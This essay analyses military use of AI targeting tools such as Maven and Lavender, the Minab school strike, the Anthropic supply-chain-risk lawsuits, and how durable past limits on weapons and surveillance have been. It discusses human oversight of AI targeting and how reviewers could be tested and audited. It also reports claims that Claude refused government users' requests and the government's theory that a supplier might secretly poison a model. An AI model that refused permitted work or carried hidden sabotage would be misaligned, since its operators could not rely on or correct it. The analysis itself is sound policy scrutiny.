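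The evidence from Gaza, which concerns targeting support, is weaker. Israel's military has used Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Some reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If those figures are right, some 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, though Israel did not attack everyone on it. The military replied that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine every target independently.

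Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The testimony of six insiders should be taken seriously, but they spoke anonymously, and no independent investigator appears to have published the review logs. The disagreement also affects the remedy. If commanders had knowingly accepted a certain error rate, giving reviewers more time would not have helped much, because they would still have applied the same standard.

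There is better evidence for Maven's speed than for its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Emelia Probasco, who found that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. This finding is fairly reliable because she studied a real unit, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the corps's soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has changed since, and no newer figures appear to be public.

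Accuracy also depends on where the military uses the software. Maven had learned to recognise objects mainly from images of the Middle East, according to ARI. When the US military wanted to follow refugees in Ukraine with it in 2022, it was of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine.

American officials publicised the speed of the 2026 campaign against Iran, so it is well established. Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Almost nothing is known about how well people checked the targets. The military's own account, which officials gave to Bloomberg and NOTUS, is that humans make the critical decisions and remain responsible for them.

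There is no good reason to doubt that someone approved each strike. But these statements are about who was responsible, and don't say how long that person had to decide or how often anyone refused approval. ARI, which campaigns for safeguards, writes that it remains unclear whether analysts could really assess the software's recommendations. The public evidence does leave this unclear, but it doesn't show that analysts were unable to assess them.

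### The strike on the school in Minab

It is reasonably well established that an American missile hit the girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, during a campaign in which Central Command was using Maven. According to press reports, the strike happened because outdated data still listed the building, once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, as a military facility.

No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude proposed, ranked or described the school, though some critics allege that AI chose it. Amodei says he doesn't know whether Claude was involved. A group of senators wrote to Hegseth about the bombing on 11 March, but there appears to be no full public account of how the school became a target.

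The known facts fit several explanations. People may have put the compound on a target list years before the war and never updated it, in which case a rule about AI would have made no difference. Software may have found the outdated record and given it a high priority. Or people may have chosen the building, but at a pace that only AI made possible, with no time to look at a recent photograph. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need to know who or what nominated the building, when someone had last looked at an image of it, and how long the reviewer spent on it.

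Under any of these explanations, human approval didn't prevent the strike. If the department is right that a person was responsible for every attack, a person approved this one.

### How much the reviewers' workload could matter

The real figures are secret, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose ten reviewers share 600 proposed targets over a 12-hour shift. Together they have 7,200 minutes, or 12 minutes for each target. On another day, five reviewers share 1,800 targets over a shift of the same length, which leaves 2 minutes for each. The software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases on both days, but the reviewers with less time catch a smaller share of its errors.

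| | Ten reviewers, 600 proposals | Five reviewers, 1,800 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each proposal | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Wrong proposals | 30 | 90 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 30% |
| Errors that pass | 12 | 63 |

A human approves every target on both days, but five times as many errors get through on the second day. The larger number of proposals explains a little under half of the increase, since reviewers who still caught 60 per cent of the errors would have let 36 through. The rest comes from weaker checking. The military would need 30 reviewers to give each of the 1,800 proposals 12 minutes.

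All these numbers are made up, and the two catch rates matter most. Nobody has published a measurement of how the catch rate falls as time runs short in real targeting. More time also doesn't help a reviewer catch some errors, such as an outdated record that is checked against the database it came from.

### The case that machines would do better

Supporters of autonomy object that defenders of human control tend to compare the machine with an ideal human, when real humans have made terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports that American drone strikes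 have killed hundreds of civilians by official count and perhaps a few thousand by independent estimates. Human cognitive biases probably contributed to many of those deaths.

Unlike software, soldiers get tired, frightened and angry. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for better proof before it shoots. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast may not feel able to wait.

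Militaries can also use AI to look for civilians. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that combine many sensors, learn how people at a site normally behave and recognise the symbols on humanitarian buildings. Such a system can pause an attack when it detects a risk. Software that compared the old record for Minab with a recent picture of the school might have stopped that strike, and it could run the same check on thousands of targets without the lapses in attention that repetitive work causes in people.

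Missile defence often leaves no time to consult a person, and jamming can cut a drone off from its operator. Even when consulting a person is possible, it may lower accuracy. Lushenko cites research finding that a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. If the AI is more accurate, a person who overrules it will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

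This case is very strong for a narrow task that engineers can test thoroughly, such as shooting down missiles over open sea. It weakens as the surroundings become more varied, because software that works well in familiar conditions can fail elsewhere without warning. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly in Germany or Russia. Enemies will also try to deceive the software. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign and made image-recognition software take it for a speed limit sign. An enemy can fool people too, but different crews make different mistakes, while a fault in a program is present in every copy.

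A more accurate machine wouldn't necessarily reduce harm to civilians, because a commander could use it to hit many more targets instead of the same number with fewer errors. In the invented example, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent before the hurried reviewers again let only 12 errors through. Mishra and colleagues call the benefits of military AI "plausible", which seems about right, since they offer no wartime data showing that AI has reduced civilian deaths.

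Greater accuracy doesn't resolve objections to autonomous killing that are based on accountability. But anyone who supports human control mainly because it protects civilians should accept less of it wherever good evidence shows that a machine protects them better.

### What a rule would have to specify

A rule that requires only a human's presence would have permitted both Patriot accidents and, as far as anyone knows, the strike on Minab. A more effective rule would first have to address how much time that person has to decide. ARI proposes at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It argues that people can hardly understand a situation in less than three seconds and gain little after about seven. One of its main sources is a study of drivers in automated cars, but working out what is happening on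 a road is easier than deciding whether a man with a rifle is a fighter. ARI says that five seconds is necessary for oversight but does not guarantee it.

For targeting support, limiting how many proposals each reviewer handles would probably work better than requiring a minimum time on each proposal. A reviewer can meet a time requirement just by waiting, but a limit forces commanders to add staff or slow down when the software produces more targets.

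The reviewer also needs recent information that the software didn't use. The House bill requires a second source, but that doesn't guarantee the reviewer will get such information. The screen could show the date of the newest image and how often the software has been wrong in similar terrain and weather. In Minab, the date alone might have prompted someone to check again.

Training should cover the particular mistakes that the software makes, and commanders should test whether the training has worked. Airports already run a similar test on screeners, using software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images. During exercises, the military could plant wrong proposals among the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch.

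Reviewers must have the authority to refuse a target without first proving that it is civilian, and their superiors shouldn't judge them by how many they approve. Kahn and colleagues warn that official procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. A low rate of refusals could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would help distinguish the two.

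Finally, the system should record who or what proposed each target, what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, what the reviewer decided and what the weapon hit. Investigators could then answer the questions about Minab in days.

With such records, the department could measure what share of wrong proposals its reviewers catch at different workloads. It would have to test people alone, software alone and both together on the same cases to find out whether machines do better. Those cases should include unfamiliar places and deliberate deception, and independent assessors should score the results. The department may already hold some of the data, since software like Maven presumably logs when people open and approve a proposal. It could publish totals without identifying targets. If reviewers caught 90 per cent of errors while spending two minutes on each proposal, that would support Hegseth's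 officials far better than another assurance that a human was in the loop.

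## Whether the government may penalise a supplier for its limits

Neither side in Anthropic's two lawsuits disputed that the department may stop buying Claude. But the government also told every other federal agency to stop using Claude, barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and designated the company a supply chain risk, which keeps its products out of other contractors' work for the department. The judges had to decide whether the law allowed the designation and whether officials made it to protect military systems or to punish a critic.

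The government usually excludes a contractor through suspension or debarment, under rules that give the company notice and a chance to respond. The department instead used two supply-chain statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so two courts reviewed decisions that Hegseth made on the same day.

### Two statutes with different definitions

In 2010, Congress passed what is now section 3252 of title 10 out of concern that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives similar powers to the heads of civilian agencies as well, through section 4713 of title 41.

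| | Section 3252 (2010) | FASCSA, section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to two of three appeals judges |
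| What an exclusion covers | The department's national security systems and technology bought for them | Technology the agency buys directly or through contractors |
| Procedure | Consult procurement officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available; explain this to Congress | Similar findings, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency may postpone in an urgent case |
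| Court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days of notice |

Under either statute the government can act on a risk before anyone has done harm, so it matters a great deal whether the supplier has to be hostile or only unreliable.

### The ruling in California

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which suspended the measures before her until she could decide the case. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary under this statute, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). The injunction did not require the department to keep using Claude. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

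Lin ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that its contract terms gave it an "operational veto", which met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

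In court the government dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's model. Its case then rested on a loss of trust in Anthropic, which it blamed on the company's statements to the press, its insistence on limits and an executive's question about one operation.

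Lin read section 3252 as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and she found no reasoning that connected stubbornness in a negotiation to sabotage. Hegseth's ultimatum also fits the sabotage theory poorly, because he had threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause, and signing a contract wouldn't stop a saboteur.

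She also found procedural failures. Hegseth had certified that no less intrusive measure would suffice, but the record did not show that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress left out the required discussion of alternatives. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

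The dates suggested to Lin that the department had decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael dated his memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". It is harder to see why Michael would want a new contract with a supplier he had just called hostile and an unacceptable threat than why he would keep talking to one that was merely difficult, as a negotiator may well do.

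### Was it retaliation for speech?

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin held that Anthropic had proved all three. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused its terms without public comment. Lin answered that the department had accepted the limits for two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility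 clearance after 18 months of vetting. She found no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

The timing is less one-sided than that suggests. Hegseth had made the "any lawful use" clause compulsory in January 2026, so limits the department once accepted had become a problem for reasons unrelated to anyone's speech. He also threatened the designation two days before Amodei published his refusal. Still, the officials' words are good evidence that the criticism mattered to them, and the measures went far beyond what the contract dispute required. They included removing Claude from the federal housing regulator, which does not protect any weapon system, and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded no statute authorised.

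Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. With notice, the company could have corrected the memo's central mistake by explaining that it can't access a model once the department has deployed it. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's 18 August decision that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it a Chinese military company.

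Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had favoured the government from the start. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered it. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. They found no sign that the dispute had stopped Anthropic from speaking, and noted evidence that the company had gained customers. But they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and sped up the case.

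At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

On 25 September Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the exclusion. According to Steptoe, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Katsas left it to the president and the secretary to balance "the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

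He then held that FASCSA doesn't require malice. A supplier can "manipulate" its product without wishing anyone harm, and it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could supply new versions. The government had lost in California because it had not shown that Anthropic might become a saboteur, and under this reading the department no longer had to show that.

The evidence of risk was that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests, and that Anthropic and the department had disagreed about whether the company's terms permitted a particular military operation. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in the field. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the decision, points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. Katsas's underlying point is still sound, because a well-meant refusal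 can endanger a soldier as much as a malicious one. An early Lawfare article found serious legal problems with the designation but also accepted that Claude raised concerns about reliability.

The supplier's ability to change its model is a weaker ground, because every maker of a language model trains and updates it. OpenAI, with its live filters, arguably has more power to interfere than Anthropic. The main difference between the two companies is that OpenAI accepted the department's clause and Anthropic didn't. On the majority's reading, a secretary who distrusts one supplier can therefore exclude it for an ability that all suppliers share.

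Katsas also accepted that immediate exclusion was the only reasonable option. On due process, he held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. The war with Iran had begun within days, which he thought justified the hurry. The department's continued use of Claude in that war counts against the claim that it feared sabotage, but less against the claim that it found Claude unreliable, since an army might keep using an unreliable tool for a few months if dropping it at once would be worse.

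On retaliation, the majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found no causal link between the speech and the harm. It concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company had campaigned for AI regulation.

Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. According to Steptoe, she thought FASCSA requires the same malicious intent as section 3252. Hegseth had made no finding of malice under FASCSA, so on her reading the exclusion was unlawful whatever the evidence of refusals. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic *did* fit the definition of a risk, which is probably a slip.)

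The text gives both readings some support. Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". If "manipulate" covers any change a supplier could make to its own product, Congress hardly needed the earlier words. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs and didn't repeat the word "adversary" from the older statute. The majority's rule of resolving doubts in the government's favour matters most in a case as close as this.

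### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed separate decisions under separate laws. Steptoe notes that the D.C. Circuit didn't dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The practical result depends on whom a contractor is working for. Take a software company that uses Claude in several parts of its business:

- In a logistics program for the Army, the department can make it remove Claude, because the FASCSA exclusion stands.
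- In work for the Food and Drug Administration, it can keep Claude, because Lin blocked Trump's order to the civilian agencies. (One of Anthropic's partners had already switched to a rival model for such a contract before her injunction.)
- In products for banks, it can also keep Claude, because Hegseth had no power to ban unrelated business.
- In its own accounts office, the position is unclear. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects case-by-case judgments, and Steptoe thinks some of the department's instructions may go further than FASCSA allows.

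By mid-October the department had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, a step that Steptoe says is necessary to apply the exclusion broadly.

The findings on retaliation are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both determinations on 3 March, after the same negotiation and public quarrel. Lin found that he had acted to punish speech, while Katsas found that speech had nothing to do with it. Both judgments can be in force because neither court binds the other, but it is hard to believe that Hegseth had such different motives for the two determinations.

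### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security adviser Susan Rice. In their brief, quoted by MeriTalk, they called the designation a "sham process" in which the conclusion came before the reasons.

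On 18 November the government opposed the request, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the panel's description of the questions as novel. The D.C. Circuit also hears all challenges to FASCSA exclusions, so no other appeals court can correct its reading of the act. Full-court rehearings are rare, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin improve Anthropic's chances. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

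The full court is unlikely to decide whether autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans with AI are lawful or wise. Lin expressly left those questions alone, and Katsas left the balancing of risks to the president and the secretary. Neither court appears to have decided whether a model's safeguards are themselves speech. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group that filed a brief with several others in California, argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices as well as what it says about them. Lin based her ruling on Anthropic's statements about its limits, so the ruling offers less certain protection to a company that builds in a safeguard and never mentions it.

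### Will other suppliers still set limits?

The former officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. The weeks before Lin's injunction provide some evidence for this. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and trade associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

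The effect could also spread beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company if it threatened to cut off a customer that doesn't pay. The majority's reasoning doesn't obviously exclude either case.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, does not think the government penalised Anthropic improperly. In the institute's response to Lin's ruling, he says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That objection applies better to a supplier that adds conditions after the military has come to depend on it than to Anthropic, whose two limits were in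 its terms from the beginning.

Thayer's side can also point out that the surviving penalty is much smaller than the one Hegseth announced. A supplier that refuses the "any lawful use" clause will probably lose its own contract with the department anyway. The FASCSA exclusion adds the loss of subcontracts and a damaging label. Anthropic has many commercial customers and can survive the exclusion, but a small company that sells mainly to defence contractors might not. The ruling is therefore likely to deter specialist military suppliers more than the largest AI companies.

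Suppliers' behaviour so far doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI won stronger limits on surveillance three days after Hegseth announced the designation, so the threat didn't stop every negotiation. Google accepted weak wording in April, perhaps out of fear, but competition for the contract would explain it just as well. Both agreements came before the September ruling. Later contracts would be better evidence if the department or the companies published them.

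The ruling may most clearly affect how companies train their models. Katsas counted Claude's refusals as evidence of risk, which gives every supplier a reason to sell the military a model that refuses less. Fewer refusals would weaken the only Anthropic safeguard that can stop secret misuse on a classified network.

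## Which limits have held up over time

Judge Lin pointed out that the department accepted Anthropic's limits for two years before turning against them. Supporters of other approaches think their limits would last longer. Rozenshtein favours a statute partly because a deal with a supplier may not survive a change of secretary, and campaigners want a treaty that would still bind governments at war. Defenders of the directive rely on the military's own interest in weapons that work to keep it in place. The record of older limits on landmines, surveillance and interrogation gives a rough idea of how realistic these hopes are.

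### Landmine policy, civilian harm and weapons testing

Since 2014, American presidents have changed policy four times on antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Barack Obama ruled out their use outside the Korean peninsula in 2014. Trump dropped that limit in January 2020, Biden restored it in June 2022, and the second Trump administration dropped it again in December 2025. None of the first three policies lasted five and a half years. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that Biden approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine in November 2024, although his own policy barred such transfers.

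Hegseth set out the latest change in a memo of 2 December, published as Department of War (2025). It lets the senior officers who run operations in each region approve the use of mines, with no geographic limit. He kept an older rule that American mines must be built to destroy themselves within 30 days. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the public learned of the memo from the Washington Post on 19 December.

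In March 2026, pictures from Iran appeared to show American anti-vehicle mines near villages. In a letter to Hegseth, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether US forces had dropped them, because the system that scatters these mines is also designed to scatter antipersonnel mines.

The department's programme for reducing civilian harm had firmer legal support because Congress had required a policy on civilian casualties and, later, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In August 2022 the department adopted a plan with 133 actions, including training on cognitive bias and "red teams" to challenge the identification of targets. Both would help people who review targets proposed by AI. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, according to DoD Inspector General (2026).

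That month, senior officials proposed that Hegseth shrink or abolish the centre. He had announced no decision by April 2026, but the programme collapsed anyway. The Army stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents, commands lost or reassigned their specialists, and the steering committee stopped meeting. The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. The department asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law requiring the centre, but the law was still in force a year later.

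The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The undersecretary for policy would not agree to draw up a plan for complying. Hegseth had some grounds for changing the civilian-protection programme, which had been badly run before the cuts, with slow hiring and no clear assignment of tasks until December 2024. But senior officers had advised him to keep it, and it may yet be partly restored, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

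Congress also created the weapons-testing office that Kelly's bill would rely on. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members. It previously had 94 staff in total, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 106 civilians alone, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

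The office was overseeing tests of 173 weapon programmes that year. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff said they had taken on more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know. Hegseth couldn't abolish the office by memo because it exists by statute, but he could leave it with too few people to do its work.

### Wiretaps and interrogation

As far as anyone knows, the US government complied with FISA, the 1978 law on wiretaps for intelligence, for nearly 23 years. On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders. The agency also collected records of domestic communications in bulk. Government lawyers argued that the president's war powers allowed this regardless of the statute.

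Few people were in a position to object. Until May 2003 John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about the programme. The administration briefed only a handful of members of Congress. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting his staff or a lawyer, which the secrecy rules forbade. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders threatened to resign over part of the programme, and Bush made changes, but the public still didn't know it existed.

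The New York Times revealed the wiretapping on 16 December 2005, having held the story for about a year at the White House's request. In January 2007 the administration put the programme under the FISA court. The following year Congress legalised much of it through section 702 and gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, exposed the bulk collection of phone records in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015. Prosecutors never charged an official over the surveillance.

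Limits on interrogation are a useful comparison because Congress legislated twice on much the same subject. The Detainee Treatment Act, which Bush signed on 30 December 2005, restricted the military to techniques listed in a published Army manual. For the CIA, it set only a general ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. In July 2007 the Justice Department secretly advised that the CIA could still use six harsh techniques, including keeping a prisoner awake for days. The CIA used such techniques on a prisoner until that November. The legal opinion became public in 2009, and a Senate committee published details of the interrogation in 2014.

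Obama extended the Army manual's interrogation limits to every agency by executive order in January 2009, and Congress made that rule law on 25 November 2015. In January 2017 a leaked draft order showed that officials in the new Trump administration were considering a return to CIA detention and harsher methods, but Trump never signed it. No breach of the 2015 law is publicly known.

The two laws differ mainly in how much they left to interpretation. A government lawyer could argue that sleep deprivation wasn't "cruel", but it is much harder to argue that a published list permits a technique it leaves out. This is a reason not to rely on a phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The evidence is limited, though, because no president since 2015 appears to have tried to get around the law.

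### Google and OpenAI

In March 2018 reporters revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to have AI analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and several resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran out in 2019. A few days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

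The department continued Maven without Google, and Palantir, which had been in the project since 2017, took on a larger role. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that Maven became a permanent programme with its own budget and helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The department planned to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the work, but nobody appears to have shown by how much.

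Google kept its pledge on weapons for six years and eight months, during which it also held a share of a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. It removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, and its executives cited global competition in AI. It signed the classified deal with the department in April 2026.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses from at least March 2023. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. A journalist noticed the change two days later. OpenAI said the old wording could have ruled out useful work, such as cybersecurity research with the Pentagon. That was a reasonable objection to a very broad ban, but by June 2025 OpenAI had a military contract.

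### The landmine treaty

The Ottawa convention, which states negotiated in 1997, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. It took effect in March 1999, and no state left for more than 26 years. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2025). All five cited regional security. Withdrawal takes six months, so the three Baltic states left in December 2025 and the other two early in 2026.

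A state that is at war when its six-month notice of withdrawal expires remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave quickly, and in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the convention, which the text doesn't allow. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), Ukraine has since produced and used antipersonnel mines, some dropped by drones. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in December 2025, but they could not enforce the treaty against a country fighting an invasion.

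The landmine convention still has 162 members, 157 of which report having no stockpile. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, so the states that left have to rebuild their stockpiles. Finland plans to start production in 2028, and Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

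### Which limits failed in secret

| Limit and who set it | How long it held | What changed or broke it | How outsiders found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US landmine policies (presidents) | Two to five years each | A president of the other party | Mostly announcements; a press report in 2025 | Possible American use in Iran |
| Civilian-harm programme (the department, under statute) | About two and a half years | Loss of staff and money | Inspector general; press | No agreed plan to comply |
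| Testing office (Congress) | Over 40 years | Staff cuts ordered by the secretary | Public order; GAO measured the effect | Less oversight of tests |
| FISA (Congress) | Nearly 23 years | A secret presidential order | A leak, after four years | Congress legalised much of the programme |
| Interrogation law of 2005 (Congress) | Under two years for the CIA | A secret legal opinion | Leaks, litigation and a Senate inquiry | A stricter law |
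| Interrogation law of 2015 (Congress) | 11 years so far | No known breach | Not applicable | A plan to revisit it came to nothing |
| Withdrawal from Maven (Google) | About seven years, until Google's classified deal | Google resumed classified AI work | Press reports of the deal | Maven had continued throughout |
| Weapons pledge (Google) | Six years and eight months | Google removed it | Google's website | A classified contract |
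| Military ban (OpenAI) | At least nine months | OpenAI rewrote it | A journalist read the new policy | Military contracts |
| Ottawa convention (states) | 26 years without a withdrawal | Five withdrawals; Ukraine's suspension | Formal notices; images of mines in use | New production |

Google's pledge outlasted each of the three earlier landmine policies, so the companies' record is better than critics might expect if judged only by how long limits last. But the pledge bound only Google. Congress and the treaty's members set the limits that lasted longest, and the 2005 interrogation law is the main exception.

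The limits broken in secret were statutes, because a president who wants to do what a statute forbids has to persuade Congress or act without telling it. A secretary who dislikes a directive can simply replace it, and a company can edit its policy. Making a limit harder to repeal gives officials more reason to hide a breach, so a strong statute also needs someone who can detect breaches.

In both cases journalists received leaks early. Inspectors general and a Senate committee later worked out what had happened, using documents that reporters couldn't get. Lawsuits forced the government to release some records but did less to stop the programmes. In 2007 an appeals court dismissed a major challenge to the wiretapping because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the agency had listened to them.

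Ten cases are too few to show how often each kind of limit fails, and they are well known largely because something went wrong. A rule that made an officer drop a bad proposal would leave little trace, which probably makes the directive's record look worse than it is. The limits also faced different pressures. FISA gave way after a terrorist attack, and the landmine treaty after Russia invaded a member's neighbour. Some of the surviving limits may never have faced an emergency.

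### Why a breach may be harder to see with AI

The mines in Iran became known because someone could photograph them, but a photograph wouldn't show a software update that changed what a drone may attack by itself. That also makes a treaty hard to verify. Within Maven, the department could raise the number of targets each reviewer handles without changing any equipment. Outsiders might learn of either change only after something had gone wrong, or not at all.

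Few people outside the department can see how it uses AI on classified networks. Its inventories of AI systems are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects by 2023, according to Toh and Ayoub. They also question whether the department itself can get enough data from its suppliers to monitor systems those companies own.

AI may also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. The wiretapping programme and Google's part in Maven became public because people who knew about them talked. If a small team with Maven can replace a large targeting cell, as Probasco found, far fewer people can notice that something is wrong.

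Software can log its own use automatically, but officials can destroy records. In November 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes from its detention programme, many of them showing interrogations, and the public learned of this only two years later. An auditor would need a copy of the logs that the people under investigation couldn't delete.

### A statute, a directive and an auditor

Congress can set minimum limits in a statute, which the secretary can't rewrite, and let the department add detail in a directive, which is easier to change. It can also have auditors or inspectors report on whether the department follows both.

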